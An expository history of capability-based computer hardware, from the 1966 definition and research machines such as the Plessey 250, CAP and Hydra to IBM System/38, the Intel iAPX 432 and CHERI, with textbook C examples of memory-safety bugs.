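# Capability hardware from the 1970s research machines to CHERI and Morello

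## What a capability is and how it differs from ordinary memory protection

A capability is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to an object with the rights its holder has over that object. The object may be a stretch of memory, a file, a printer or another program. A program can reach an object only if it holds a capability for it, and can use the object only in the ways the capability permits. Capability hardware enforces these rules in the processor, so ordinary software cannot forge a capability or add rights to one it already has.

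Engineers built such processors from about 1970, and most of the machines disappeared in the 1980s. The idea returned with CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a project that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010. Morello, a prototype CHERI processor from the chip designer Arm, appeared in 2022. Almost all other general-purpose computers protect memory more coarsely, by keeping whole running programs apart.

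### The definition of 1966

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the term "capability" dates from 1966, although machines from Burroughs and Rice University already had a similar kind of addressing. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in a design that existed only on paper. It described a supervisor, the core of what would now be an operating system, for a computer that runs many people's programs at once. Such a computer has to stop one person's program from damaging another's while letting people share programs and data when they choose to.

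Dennis and Van Horn gave each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object and records what the computation may do with it. For a segment, meaning a block of memory with a definite length, the entry permits some combination of reading, writing and executing. The program never handles the entry. It refers to a word of memory by two numbers, the capability's position in the list and the word's position in the segment, so [3, 40] means word 40 of the segment that capability 3 points to. Before accessing the memory, the system looks up entry 3 and checks that it permits the intended action and that the segment extends as far as word 40. If any check fails, the process stops and the computation that set it up takes over.

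A program cannot forge a capability because it refers to capabilities only by their positions in a list. A number with no entry in the list gives it no access. A computation can grant a capability to another computation that it has created, with the same rights or fewer, but only if it holds that capability itself. *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) reports a talk in which Carl Shaw, of the processor company Codasip, attributed the scheme's poor performance to the need to go through this list, the C-list, to reach memory.

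*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that fixed much of the field's vocabulary, defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that is "incontestable proof that the presenter is authorized" to use the object it names. It also sketches a way to do without the protected list. Each word of memory has one extra bit, a tag, which is on only if the word holds a capability. Ordinary store instructions always turn the tag off, so a program can keep capabilities anywhere among its data, and the hardware will reject any counterfeit it writes.

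### Rows and columns

The usual way to compare capabilities with their main rival is a table that Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called the access matrix. Each row belongs to a domain, which for present purposes can be a program, and each column to an object. The cell where they meet holds the rights that the program has over the object. Here is a small one, for a shared computer that charges its users:

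| | Source file | Statistics file | Billing file |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor** | read, write | none | none |
| **Compiler** | read | write | none |
| **Billing program** | none | read | read, write |

On a real machine most cells are empty, so nobody stores the whole matrix. A system can store each column with its object as an access control list, which records who may do what to that object. The list for the statistics file is "compiler: write; billing program: read". Or the system can store each row with its program as a capability list, which records what that program may do to each object. The compiler's list is "source file: read; statistics file: write".

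Saltzer and Schroeder compared an access control list to a shop clerk who checks a customer's name against a list of credit accounts, and a capability system to a lock that opens for whoever has the key. The clerk has to identify the customer and search the list each time. The lock requires neither step, which makes it fast, but it keeps no record of how the holder got the key.

With access control lists, an administrator can find out who can reach the billing file by reading one list, and can shut somebody out by deleting one line. With capabilities, the same administrator might have to search the whole machine for copies. Saltzer and Schroeder considered this difficulty in reviewing and withdrawing access the chief weakness of the simple capability system. They listed its strengths as efficiency, simplicity and the freedom it gives programs to pass exactly the access that a task needs.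 They observed that most real systems mix the two, with lists where people set permissions and something like capabilities underneath for speed. Linux still does this. When a program opens a file, the system checks the file's permissions once and returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for an entry in a protected table. In the talk that Edge reports, Shaw counted these descriptors among the system's vestiges of capabilities, since one process can pass them to another and the rights go with them.

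At any given moment, the rows and the columns hold the same information, but the choice between them is more than bookkeeping, as the example of a lost billing file will show below. The matrix also leaves out a more basic detail, how large an "object" has to be before the machine can protect it.

### What an ordinary machine protects

The simplest memory protection in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial is a single register holding two numbers, a base and a bound. The base is the lowest address the running program may use, and the bound is the number of locations it may use starting there. The hardware checks every address against both numbers. Only the supervisor can change them. The instruction that loads the register works only while a particular bit in the processor is on, and a user program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor.

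Modern processors protect memory with a memory management unit, or MMU. The operating system runs each program as a process with its own range of addresses, and divides memory into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes. For each process it keeps a table that records where each page is in physical memory and whether the process may read, write or execute it. When the program uses an address, the MMU finds the page in the table, checks the permission and substitutes the physical address. If the table has no entry for the page, or the entry forbids the action, the processor stops the program and transfers control to the operating system. Two processes can use the same address to reach different memory because each has its own table.

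Shaw called a page-table entry a form of capability because it pairs a region of memory with permissions, but the entry covers a whole page and applies equally to every instruction in the process. A web browser may keep thousands of separate objects in its pages, and the MMU has no information about where one ends and the next begins. The programming language C, in which much of the most exposed software is written, doesn't supply that information either. C programs reach their data through pointers, which *Balancing Disruption and Deployability in the CHERI Instruction-Set Architecture (ISA)* (Watson, Neumann and Moore, 2017) describes as "unprotected and unconstrained integers". A pointer is just an address, so a program can do arithmetic on it, and the processor will accept the resulting address just as it would the original.

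So a C program can overrun an array without leaving its own process:

```c
char name[8];
int is_admin = 0;
strcpy(name, "Bartholomew");
if (is_admin)
    open_vault();
```

The array `name` has room for eight characters, but `strcpy` copies text up to and including the zero byte that marks its end, without checking whether it fits. "Bartholomew" with its zero byte needs twelve bytes, so the last four overwrite whatever lies after the array. If the compiler has put `is_admin` there, its value is no longer zero, and the vault opens. The MMU allows the write because both variables are on pages that this process may write to. The program lacks spatial memory safety, the property that a program cannot read or write outside the object that a pointer refers to.

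A pointer can also go wrong by outliving its object:

```c
char *note = malloc(16);
free(note);
char *key = malloc(16);
strcpy(key, "hunter2");
puts(note);
```

Here `malloc` obtains a block of 16 bytes and `free` gives it back. Many allocators hand the most recently freed block to the next request of the same size, so `key` may well receive the block that `note` used to have. If it does, the last line prints the password, because `note` still contains the old address. A program with temporal memory safety cannot use a pointer to reach memory that has been freed and reallocated.

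Capabilities address these two failures differently. Suppose every pointer is a capability with bounds, the lowest and highest addresses it can reach. The copy of "Bartholomew" then stops at the ninth byte. Bounds don't protect the password, because `note` still points to a block of the right size in the right place. The system must somehow cancel the old pointer before it reuses the memory. *CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2024) attributes spatial safety to bounds, and temporal safety to tags, which let the system find every pointer, combined with revocation, which takes back capabilities already handed out.

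Splitting a program into several processes, as browsers do, gives finer protection with an MMU. But a function call between the parts then becomes a message between processes, and each additional address space makes more work for the MMU, so the method scales poorly and would be impractical for protecting each array.

### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities concerns a compiler whose code had no memory error. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in SYSX. The directory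 also held the customers' billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

A user of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The loss of the billing records then took four steps:

1. A user ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the output file.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested to write there.
3. The operating system saw the compiler's license for SYSX and opened the file.
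4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

In the matrix above, the license had put "write" into the empty cell where the compiler's row meets the billing file. Hardy shows that this mistake was hard to fix. The compiler could not refuse all names in other directories, since users had good reason to send output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory, and banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing for each file between its own authority and the user's. That would have stopped this attack, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and access to things other than files had separate rules.

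Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was supposed to write statistics under its own license and debugging output under the user's rights, but a file name carries neither. He left it to the reader to show that access control lists do not help, which is easy to do with the matrix. Removing the compiler from the billing file's list protects that file. But the compiler must stay on the statistics file's list, so a user can type (SYSX)STAT as the name for the debugging output, and the compiler will overwrite its own statistics. The list can record that the compiler may write to the file, but not on whose behalf.

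In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file. A user who wants debugging output must give the compiler a capability to write to the chosen file. The attack fails at step 1 because the user has no such capability for the billing file and cannot make one from its name. Steps 2 and 3 no longer occur, because the compiler writes through the capability it was given and does not look up a name. Each capability contains both a reference and the permission to use it, so the compiler cannot combine one party's reference with another party's permission.

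Hardy was not a neutral witness, since by 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, which sold KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities. He gave no figures for his remark that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but his argument does not depend on it. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to the older mechanisms sometimes had the drawbacks of both, which matters for any design that has to run existing software.

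The Tymshare system violated two principles. Least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it, requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The compiler's license violated this by granting access to a directory when the compiler needed only one file. Intentional use, which Watson and colleagues treat as central to CHERI alongside least privilege, requires software that holds several privileges to select explicitly the one it is exercising. A compiler with access to the statistics file alone would satisfy least privilege but still violate intentional use if it opened files by name.

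### Multics and the choice of 1975

Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* already lists least privilege among the principles behind Multics, a time-sharing system he had helped to design. MIT developed Multics with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. It was not a capability machine, but it had several of the parts of one, and later writers sometimes count it among the ancestors of such machines.

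Multics kept all stored information in segments, each with an access control list. A process carried an identifier such as Jones.Inventory.a, for the user Jones on the project Inventory, and the supervisor compared this with the list before it let the process use a segment. If the name matched, the supervisor wrote a descriptor for the segment, with flags for reading, writing and executing, into a table for that process. The hardware then checked the flags at every reference. Schroeder and Saltzer point out in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* that this made the segment the smallest unit that the system could protect separately. The hardware could not protect an array from code that had access to other data in the same segment, just as page protection today cannot separate an array from other data on the same page.

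Within a process, Multics had eight protection rings, numbered from 0. Code in ring 0 had the most access, and each higher ring had a subset of the access of the one below. A program could move to a lower ring only by entering at designated points called gates. Rings protected a supervisor from its users well enough, but they could not protect two programs from each other, because the program in the lower ring had all the access of the other. Schroeder and Saltzer knew this, but they considered a general scheme, with any number of domains and no fixed ranking among them, still a difficult research problem. The designers were confident they could finish rings.

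The descriptors in a Multics table resemble capabilities, but a Multics program could not store a descriptor among its own data or pass it to another program as an argument. The supervisor granted access by checking for the user's name on an access control list, and used descriptors to record the decision. Free copying made capabilities useful to programmers but also hard to control. Until someone solved this problem, Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975, it was best to confine copying to the lowest layer of the system, with access control lists above. The Plessey 250 and Cambridge's CAP computer instead let programs handle capabilities, but only in segments reserved for them.

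## Research machines that kept capabilities in tables

Keeping capabilities in segments reserved for them prevents forgery without marking individual words of memory. On the Plessey 250 and CAP, ordinary arithmetic and store instructions worked only on data segments. A program could copy a capability from one capability segment to another, but it had no instruction for writing one from scratch. It used a capability by giving its position, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design.

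On both the Plessey 250 and CAP, a capability stored in a table held the number of an entry in another table instead of a memory address. That entry gave the address or led to further tables. This made segments easy to move in memory, but a processor that followed the whole chain for every access would have read more table entries than data. Both machines therefore kept the results of recent lookups in registers, which the program managed on the Plessey 250 and the hardware managed on CAP.

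### From Chicago to Plessey and Cambridge

The University of Chicago's Institute for Computer Research made the first attempt at capability hardware with the Magic Number Machine, which it began in 1967. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), the Institute wanted a general-purpose computer that could also be used for research and for connecting new kinds of equipment. Levy suspects that this was too ambitious. The group ran out of money before it had a finished machine to measure.

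The Chicago design had six capability registers. A program would load a capability into one of them and then use it for any number of accesses. Each capability contained the segment's memory address, which kept loading simple but made segments hard to move, because the system would have to find and correct every copy of every capability for the segment. CAL-TSS, a software project at Berkeley, avoided this by keeping all addresses in one central table and storing only a table index in each capability. Berkeley abandoned CAL-TSS in 1971 because of poor performance, but the Plessey 250 later combined a central table with capability registers like Chicago's.

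Maurice Wilkes of the University of Cambridge linked these projects. Wilkes and Needham recall in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System* (1979) that Wilkes visited Chicago in June 1968 and August 1969. There he met Robert Fabry, a graduate student working on the machine. Wilkes described capabilities in a book on time-sharing and sent a draft to Jack Cotton at Plessey, a British company that was designing a controller for computerized telephone exchanges. Cotton added capabilities to the design, and Fabry later advised the company. The resulting System 250 was the first computer with capability hardware to work and the first to be offered for sale.

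Plessey aimed for a mean time between failures of 50 years for the System 250. Up to eight processors shared the memory, so one faulty processor could in principle ruin the work of the others. Capabilities limited the damage to the segments the faulty processor could reach at the time. But a single wrong bit in a capability could direct a program to another program's data, so the hardware had to check capabilities carefully for errors. *The Plessey System 250*, Levy's chapter on the machine, reports the reliability target but no measured failure rate or speed. In 1984 the British armed forces were still using the machine for communications. Levy thought its narrow purpose, and the simplicity this allowed, probably explained what success it had.

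Cambridge began CAP in 1970. Wilkes and Roger Needham planned it, and David Wheeler was in charge of the hardware. Needham and Walker (1977) state in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* that the aim was to give each module of a program access to exactly the data it needs. From 1976 CAP ran a complete operating system with compilers and a filing system, and people outside the project used it for their own work. Levy calls it the first successful university-built capability system to include both hardware and software.

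### One memory read on the Plessey 250

Suppose a program wants word 26 of a segment that is 500 words long and starts at address 20,000. It holds a capability for the segment but has not yet loaded it into a register. The read then takes four steps:

1. The program executes the instruction LOAD CAPABILITY, giving the position of the capability in a capability segment. The hardware reads the capability, a 24-bit word that contains access rights and an index, say 317.
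2. The hardware reads entry 317 of the System Capability Table, which all the processors share. The entry contains the segment's address and length, with a checksum to catch errors.
3. The hardware combines the rights, the address and the length in one of the program's eight capability registers, say C2.
4. The program executes a load instruction that names register C2 and offset 26. The hardware checks that 26 is within the segment and that the rights include reading, then reads address 20,026.

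The load therefore needs two table lookups, one for the capability and one for the shared table. Later reads through C2 need only step 4, which uses no table. A register must hold a capability for the capability segment in step 1, or the program has to load that capability first.

When the processor switches between processes, the system saves each capability's rights and table index, but not the address held in the capability register. It must look up each address again when the process resumes. Moving a segment therefore means changing one table entry and checking the registers of the processes running at that moment.

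The Plessey 250 had no privileged mode, the state in which a conventional operating system can do things that other programs cannot. Wilkes and Needham explain how a machine can manage without one by comparing memory protection to preventing the unauthorized firing of a gun. One can allow only trusted people to load the gun, or one can guard the ammunition. A conventional processor takes the first approach and allows only the operating system to use the instructions that load the address registers. A capability machine takes the second and allows any program to load the registers, but only with capabilities it already has.

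### The same read on CAP

A CAP program referred to memory by a three-part address and had no capability registers to manage. In Needham and Walker's example, 4/3/26 means word 26 of the segment whose capability is in slot 3 of capability segment 4. A program could use up to 16 capability segments at a time, each with up to 256 slots.

The processor's capability unit had 64 registers for capabilities that the machine had already worked out. When a program used the address 4/3/26, the unit searched these registers four at a time for 4/3. If it found a match, it checked the offset, 26, and the access rights, then accessed memory directly.

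If there was no match, the microprogram took over. This is the code inside a processor that carries out its more complicated instructions as a series of small steps. For an ordinary user's process it did the following:

1. It read slot 3 of capability segment 4, which pointed to an entry in the Process Resource List, a table of everything that this process could ever use.
2. It read that entry, which pointed to a capability belonging to the Master Coordinator, the program at the root of the operating system.
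3. It read the Master Coordinator's capability, which pointed to an entry in the Master Resource List.
4. It read that entry, the only one of the four that contained an actual memory address.

Each entry could narrow the part of memory that the previous ones allowed, or remove rights, but could never add rights. The microprogram put the combined result into one of the 64 registers and tried the program's instruction again. In *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, Levy says that each word a user process reads requires four extra memory references, unless the capability unit already holds the result. If the microprogram needed another capability that was missing from the unit, such as the one for capability segment 4, it stopped, loaded that capability and started again, sometimes more than once.

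The count for CAP is Levy's, and the others follow from the loading sequences that Levy describes:

| | Chicago design | Plessey 250 | CAP, user process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What loads the register** | the program | the program | the microprogram |
| **Table entries read, capability loaded** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Table entries read, capability not loaded** | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **What changes when a segment moves** | every capability for it | one table entry, plus loaded registers | one table entry, plus loaded registers |

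The chain of lookups on CAP was twice as long as Plessey's because the designers wanted every process to be able to act as an operating system for the processes below it. A parent process wrote its child's resource list directly and needed no special privilege to do so. It could not grant access it lacked, because every entry in the child's list referred to one of the parent's own capabilities. Each further generation would have added two more lookups.

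The registers avoided most of this overhead as long as there were enough of them. For each capability in use, the unit also had to hold the capability for the segment that stored it, and others for the process and its parent. Two procedures that used the same segment usually referred to it by different positions, so the unit could hold several copies of the same capability. Wilkes and Needham had expected 64 registers to be more than enough, but found them only adequate.

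### Entering another domain

The capabilities that a process can use at a given moment make up its domain. If a process had only one domain, a compiler with access to a private statistics file would have to share that access with its callers. A protected procedure avoids this by having its own capabilities, which a process gains when it enters the procedure and loses when it leaves. The caller needs an enter capability, which lets it start the procedure but not inspect its contents.

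Hardy's compiler shows how this worked on CAP. Suppose the compiler is a protected procedure with its own capability for the statistics file, and a user wants debugging output in their own file.

1. The user's program copies its capability for the output file into a capability segment reserved for arguments. It can remove rights from the copy, for example so that the compiler can write to the file but not read it.
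2. The program executes the instruction ENTER and gives its enter capability for the compiler.
3. The microprogram saves a record of the caller's situation. It replaces three of the caller's capability segments with the compiler's, for code, workspace and private data, and hands over the segment of arguments.
4. The compiler begins at the first word of its code. It can reach the statistics file and the output file, but not the rest of the user's data.
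5. The compiler executes RETURN, and the microprogram restores the caller's capability segments.

The operating system used the same mechanism for its own services. For instance, a file directory was a protected procedure with private access to the directory's contents. A user with an enter capability for the procedure could call it to store or fetch items.

Needham and Walker give no time for ENTER, but the instruction did little work. It saved six words and changed five of the sixteen entries that defined the process's capability segments. The caller's capabilities could stay in the capability unit, disabled, during the call, so the machine did not have to reload them all after a short call. The builders certainly treated calls as fast, since they wrote protected procedures even for jobs with nothing to protect, such as finding the text that explains an error number.

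Setting up a protected procedure involved more overhead than calling one. CAP needed a separate instance of the procedure for each object protected this way, with its own table entries and a description in the filing system. Levy reports that this overhead limited the method's use inside the operating system, which often issued simpler tokens called "software capabilities" instead. These had the same protection against forgery, but a system procedure interpreted their bits.

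On the Plessey 250, the CALL instruction replaced two registers, the one for the current code and the one that led to the rest of the program's capabilities. It left five others unchanged so that caller and procedure could use them to pass arguments quickly. Any capability the caller forgot to clear from those registers was available to the procedure, and any the procedure left there was available to the caller on return. Programmers who wanted to prevent leaks had to clear the registers themselves. Chicago's earlier design protected the procedure from its caller but exposed more of the caller's capabilities, giving the procedure access to everything the caller had.

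### Hydra and the cost of doing it in software

Hydra was the kernel, or core, of the operating system for C.mmp, a computer that Carnegie Mellon University built between 1971 and 1977. C.mmp connected as many as 16 PDP-11 minicomputers to one shared memory. *HYDRA/C.mmp* (Wulf, Levin and Harbison, 1981) traces the project to a study of computers for artificial intelligence research. The project's main purpose was to find out how well many small processors could work together. Carnegie Mellon also wanted users to be able to write their own file systems, schedulers and command languages as ordinary programs, and Hydra used capabilities to protect those programs' data from one another.

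The PDP-11 was a standard commercial processor with no support for capabilities, so Hydra enforced them entirely in software. The kernel kept the capabilities where user programs could not reach them and carried out every operation on them. Levy's chapter *The Hydra System* explains that an object had one part for data and one for capabilities, and that a program could not read either part with its own instructions. To read data, the program gave the kernel the position of a capability in its C-list, and the kernel checked the rights and copied the data into memory that the program could use. Whole pages of memory were an exception, because ordinary instructions could read a page once the kernel had made it accessible.

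All procedures on Hydra were protected procedures. When a program called one, the kernel created a new object, the local name space, to hold the capabilities for that call. Some came from the procedure and some from the caller. The kernel could also add rights to a capability that the caller passed. For example, a user might have a capability for a message port that gave no access to the port's internal data. When the user called the procedure for sending a message, the kernel checked that the object was a port and gave the procedure a version of the capability that did allow access. A single procedure could therefore serve every port in the system, whereas each protected object on CAP needed its own instance.

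In the spring of 1977 Patrick McGehearty timed the kernel during five tasks: opening and closing two text editors and printing a small file. Wulf and colleagues report these results:

| Kernel operation | Average time | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| **Read data from an object** | 1.8 ms | 0.7 ms |
| **Fetch a capability from an object** | 3.3 ms | 0.8 ms |
| **Create an object** | 29.4 ms | 7.5 ms |
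| **Call a procedure** | 69.8 ms | 31.2 ms |
| **Return from a procedure** | 42.9 ms | 16.4 ms |

All but a few operations took more than 0.7 milliseconds, the time of about 150 ordinary instructions. Most of that time was spent entering the kernel safely, a delay that Wulf and colleagues blame largely on the design of the PDP-11. At the same rate, an average procedure call and return took as long as about 24,000 instructions. Sending a message to another process and getting the reply took much less time, about 14 milliseconds, although programmers usually expect a procedure call to be faster.

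McGehearty made these measurements before anyone had tuned Hydra, and on the slower of the two PDP-11 models that C.mmp used. Later improvements reduced a call to 20 to 30 milliseconds, and a call with its return to 40 to 50. He had also picked tasks that used the kernel heavily, in which it took 45 to 57 percent of the processors' time, not counting interrupts. The call mechanism accounted for 7 percent of the kernel operations but 36 percent of the time they took. By contrast, a speech-recognition program called HARPY did nearly all its work without the kernel and could use the full power of the machine.

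Much of the overhead arose because Hydra's designers wrongly expected objects to resemble files, fairly large and long-lived, and gave every one the machinery for permanent storage. Over three weeks in the summer of 1978, Guy Almes recorded that Hydra destroyed 1,007,621 objects, more than 98 percent of which it had never written to disk. Many were the name spaces that Hydra created for calls. Creating a name space took about 30 of the 70 milliseconds in McGehearty's average call.

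In a paper that Wilkes and Needham reprinted, Herbert, who designed a later protection system for CAP, argued that software kernels encouraged complexity. Because entering the kernel is slow, he reasoned, programmers put more work into each operation so that they can enter it less often, and the kernel grows. He estimated that changing domain in software could take a thousand times as long as a simple procedure call in hardware. Hydra's kernel did grow to about 100,000 lines, far more than its designers had imagined, but the protection mechanism made up only 6.6 percent of the code. Input and output made up more than a quarter, and error handling was spread throughout the kernel.

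### What the builders concluded

Wulf and colleagues thought Hydra a great success and still considered capabilities the right basis for such a system. They admitted that its calls were too slow but denied that the slowness was "endemic to the approach". Almes's figures support them on this point, since they show the kernel doing a great deal of unnecessary work. In a second design they would have planned for small, short-lived objects, and they would have liked a processor whose instructions addressed memory through capabilities. They saw no reason why changing domain should take more than about a dozen instruction times, but this remained a guess because no second Hydra was built. They also listed unsolved problems, including how to take a capability back and whom to charge for storing an object that nobody owned.

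The Cambridge group, which had put the mechanism in hardware, had different regrets. The hierarchy of processes had doubled the number of lookups and proved nearly useless. When an interrupt stopped a process, CAP saved its state where its parent could read it. Wilkes and Needham imagine a procedure that keeps a confidential table and gives out only statistical summaries. A user could write a parent process, have its child call the procedure repeatedly, and search the state saved at each interrupt for a way to reach the table. To prevent this, a parent must not pass enter capabilities to its children, but without them the children could not use the filing system or most other services. The operating system ended up with the Master Coordinator and one level of processes below it, and every user's process still went through four lookups when a capability was not loaded.

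Herbert's new design dropped the hierarchy. Each capability would point to an entry in a single central table, much as on the Plessey 250, so processes could exchange capabilities freely and the microprogram would follow a shorter chain. The design could run on the existing CAP hardware with a new microprogram.

Protected procedures were the great success. They pushed programmers to divide the system into small, self-contained parts more than Wilkes and Needham had foreseen. Needham and Walker found that programmers came to use them as the natural building blocks of their programs. The description of a procedure listed everything it could reach, so anyone tracing the cause of damaged data could start with the procedures that had a capability for it.

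The hardware could enforce narrow limits on access, but people had to choose those limits. When D. J. Cook audited the operating system in 1978, he found many procedures with more privileges than they needed. Some of the excess privileges were in the part of the system that kept track of permanent objects, where functions had been added one at a time without anyone noticing the overall effect. By the time of the audit, all the programs that depended on this part worked, and the team had little incentive to change them.

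Small segments also caused trouble. In principle, capabilities favour putting each item of data in its own segment, but the system had to do extra work to move each segment between memory and disk, so CAP's programmers sometimes combined items they would have preferred to keep separate. Tags would have reduced the number of segments, but Wilkes and Needham decided against them for a system like CAP. Tags would have left capabilities scattered among the data throughout memory, and Wilkes and Needham could see no way to manage them except by long searches, for instance whenever the system was about to destroy a segment. Tags also made every word of memory longer, and they expected memory to become the most expensive part of a computer. They accepted that someone might find an elegant way to manage scattered capabilities, and that savings from having fewer small segments might offset the extra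 bits.

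## Capability machines sold as products: IBM System/38 and Intel iAPX 432

IBM announced System/38, a computer with tagged memory, in 1978. The next year, Wilkes and Needham explained why they had rejected tags for CAP. System/38 avoided the long searches they feared by never giving two objects the same address. IBM sold it to businesses, and its descendants are still on the market. Intel began work on its own capability processor, the iAPX 432, in 1975 and gave it tables like those in Hydra and the Plessey 250. The 432 went on sale in 1981, but it ran very slowly and few customers bought it.

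### Pointers among the data

System/38 grew out of Future System, an IBM project of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Designers in Rochester, Minnesota, adapted ideas from that project for companies that needed to process transactions and search databases (Levy 1984, *The IBM System/38*). IBM delivered the first machines in 1980. At first customers could program them only in COBOL and RPG III, two languages for business software.

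IBM called a capability a "pointer". Each pointer took up four 32-bit words (16 bytes), and a program could keep it anywhere among its data. Main memory used 40 bits to store each word: 32 for the contents, seven for error correction and one for a tag that programs could not see. When a program stored a pointer with one of the instructions for that purpose, the hardware set the tags of all four words. If an ordinary instruction later changed any of those words, the hardware cleared that word's tag and the pointer stopped working.

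An instruction that needed a pointer accepted one only if all four tags were on and the pointer began at an address divisible by 16. Without the second condition, a program could have used the last half of one pointer and the first half of the next as a pointer that nobody had granted.

The system also had to preserve the tags on disk, where each page held 512 bytes of data and an eight-byte header. The header recorded whether the page contained any pointers and where the first one was. A page had room for at most 32 pointers, so 32 bits were enough to mark their positions. The system stored these bits in unused space inside the first pointer, and the hardware rebuilt the tags when it read the page back.

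### One address space for everything

System/38 put every object, in memory or on disk, into a single range of 2<sup>64</sup> addresses that all processes shared. The microcode moved pages between disk and memory as programs needed them, so programs used permanent and temporary objects in the same way, and the machine needed no traditional file system.

Forty of the 64 address bits identified a group of segments, and the system never reused an identifier. The hardware could handle only 48 bits of an address, so the system kept the top 16 in a header stored with the segment. When a program used a pointer, the machine compared the pointer's top 16 bits with those in the header. If they differed, the original object no longer existed, and the machine refused the access. The system could therefore delete an object without first finding the pointers to it.

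System/38 provided temporal memory safety for whole objects. Although it tagged individual words, it enforced spatial protection only at segment boundaries. A program could add any offset to a pointer as long as the result stayed inside the same segment, so two arrays in one segment had no protection from each other.

### Two kinds of pointer

System/38 also had, in effect, access control lists. Each user's profile listed the objects they owned and the rights other owners had granted them. An owner could grant a right to another user's profile and later revoke it. Levy found no such means of revocation in the earlier capability machines he examined.

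IBM combined profiles with capabilities by offering two forms of pointer. An authorized pointer contained access rights, and any process that received a copy could use them. The machine did not check a profile, so access was faster, but the owner could not revoke that access while the object existed. An unauthorized pointer identified the object but contained no rights. Each time a process used one, the machine checked the object's public rights and, if those were not enough, the rights in the user's profile.

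The owner could choose authorized or unauthorized pointers for each object, but the programmer then had to keep track of which kind a program was handling. If the pointers in a tree of linked segments were authorized, a user could share the tree by passing the pointer to its root. Otherwise, the owner also had to grant each reader rights to every segment separately.

System/38 built its protected procedures on profiles too. A program's owner could let it use the owner's profile as well as the caller's, so that it could reach objects the caller could not. The program then had authority from two sources, which Hardy blamed for the loss of Tymshare's billing file. The owner could keep the programs it called from using the owner's profile, but this did not separate the two sources within the program itself.

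### What survived in the AS/400

Compilers for System/38 produced code for an instruction interface rather than for the machine's actual processor. *The IBM System/38*, by the machine's designers Dahlby, Henry and colleagues, likens this interface more to a high-level language than to a conventional machine. It had no registers, for instance, and a single instruction added numbers of any type. An instruction called CREATE PROGRAM translated the compiler's output into the processor's own code and sealed the result inside an object that no user could inspect.

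IBM (1978) presented the System/38's translation layer as a way to adopt new technology and new kinds of storage without disturbing customers' programs. The layer also supported the machine's protection, since customers could not supply lower-level code and IBM's translator determined which instructions reached the processor.

The AS/400 replaced System/38 in 1988, and its operating system is now called IBM i. IBM kept the processor hidden after removing capabilities from users' programs. In *Capability Based Addressing*, a mailing list post, Carr (1998) passed on an explanation from "Dr. Frank S.", evidently Frank Soltis, one of System/38's designers. Soltis wrote that System/38 had been a capability machine, with the rights in the high-order bits of each pointer. To obtain C2 certification, a US government security rating, IBM "had to take the capabilities out of the pointers for all user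 code", though the operating system kept using them. Soltis concluded that the AS/400 was not a capability-based machine.

He did not explain the conflict, but authorized pointers probably caused it. C2 allowed only authorized users to give access to people who lacked it, but anyone holding an authorized pointer could pass it on. Without the rights, a user's pointer still identified an object, much like System/38's unauthorized pointers. The system had to find the permission elsewhere, so the pointer was no longer a capability by the definition used since 1966.

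By the time Soltis wrote, IBM had moved the AS/400 to a different family of processors. He expected that longer addresses would not require users to change their code either, because the interface still hid the hardware.

### One memory read on the iAPX 432

Intel began the iAPX 432 as a successor to the 8080, the chip in many of the first personal computers. Levy's chapter *The Intel iAPX 432* describes the early aim as a system much like Hydra, but in silicon. The processor was too large for one chip, so Intel divided it between two and added a third for input and output. Design and layout took more than 100 person-years.

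The 432 protected capabilities without tags by dividing each segment into two parts, one for data and one for capabilities, which Intel called access descriptors. The hardware allowed only data instructions on the first part and only capability instructions on the second. This let a program keep related data and capabilities in one segment, though it could not mix them freely as on System/38.

Information about where an object was in memory stood in a single object descriptor, which all the capabilities for that object led to. Suppose a program wants to read a number from an object. If the processor has none of the information at hand, it does the following:

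1. It reads the access descriptor that the instruction names. This contains access rights and two 12-bit numbers, say 5 and 212.
2. It reads entry 5 of the Object Table Directory, which serves the whole system and gives the location of an object table.
3. It reads entry 212 of that table. This is the object descriptor, which contains the object's address, length and type.
4. It checks the rights and the length, then reads the number.

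Levy considered the overhead of steps 2 and 3 comparable to that of ordinary virtual memory. The chip also had small caches that held recent translations, so it could often skip these steps.

With 12 bits for each number, the system could hold at most about 16.8 million objects at a time, so it had to reuse table entries. A capability left over from a finished procedure might then point to a new object. To prevent this, the hardware gave each object a level, which was one higher for each nested procedure call, and blocked the copying of a capability into any segment that would outlive the object. When a procedure returned, the system could discard its short-lived objects at once because no capability for them remained. Longer-lived objects came from a separate pool, where a garbage collector found and freed those that could no longer be reached.

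### Every call a protected call

A module on the 432 was an object called a domain, which held capabilities for the module's procedures and private data. Other programs received a capability for only the public part. A call then worked like this:

1. The program executes CALL and names the domain and the procedure it wants.
2. The processor takes a context object from a list prepared in advance. This object will hold everything the procedure can reach directly.
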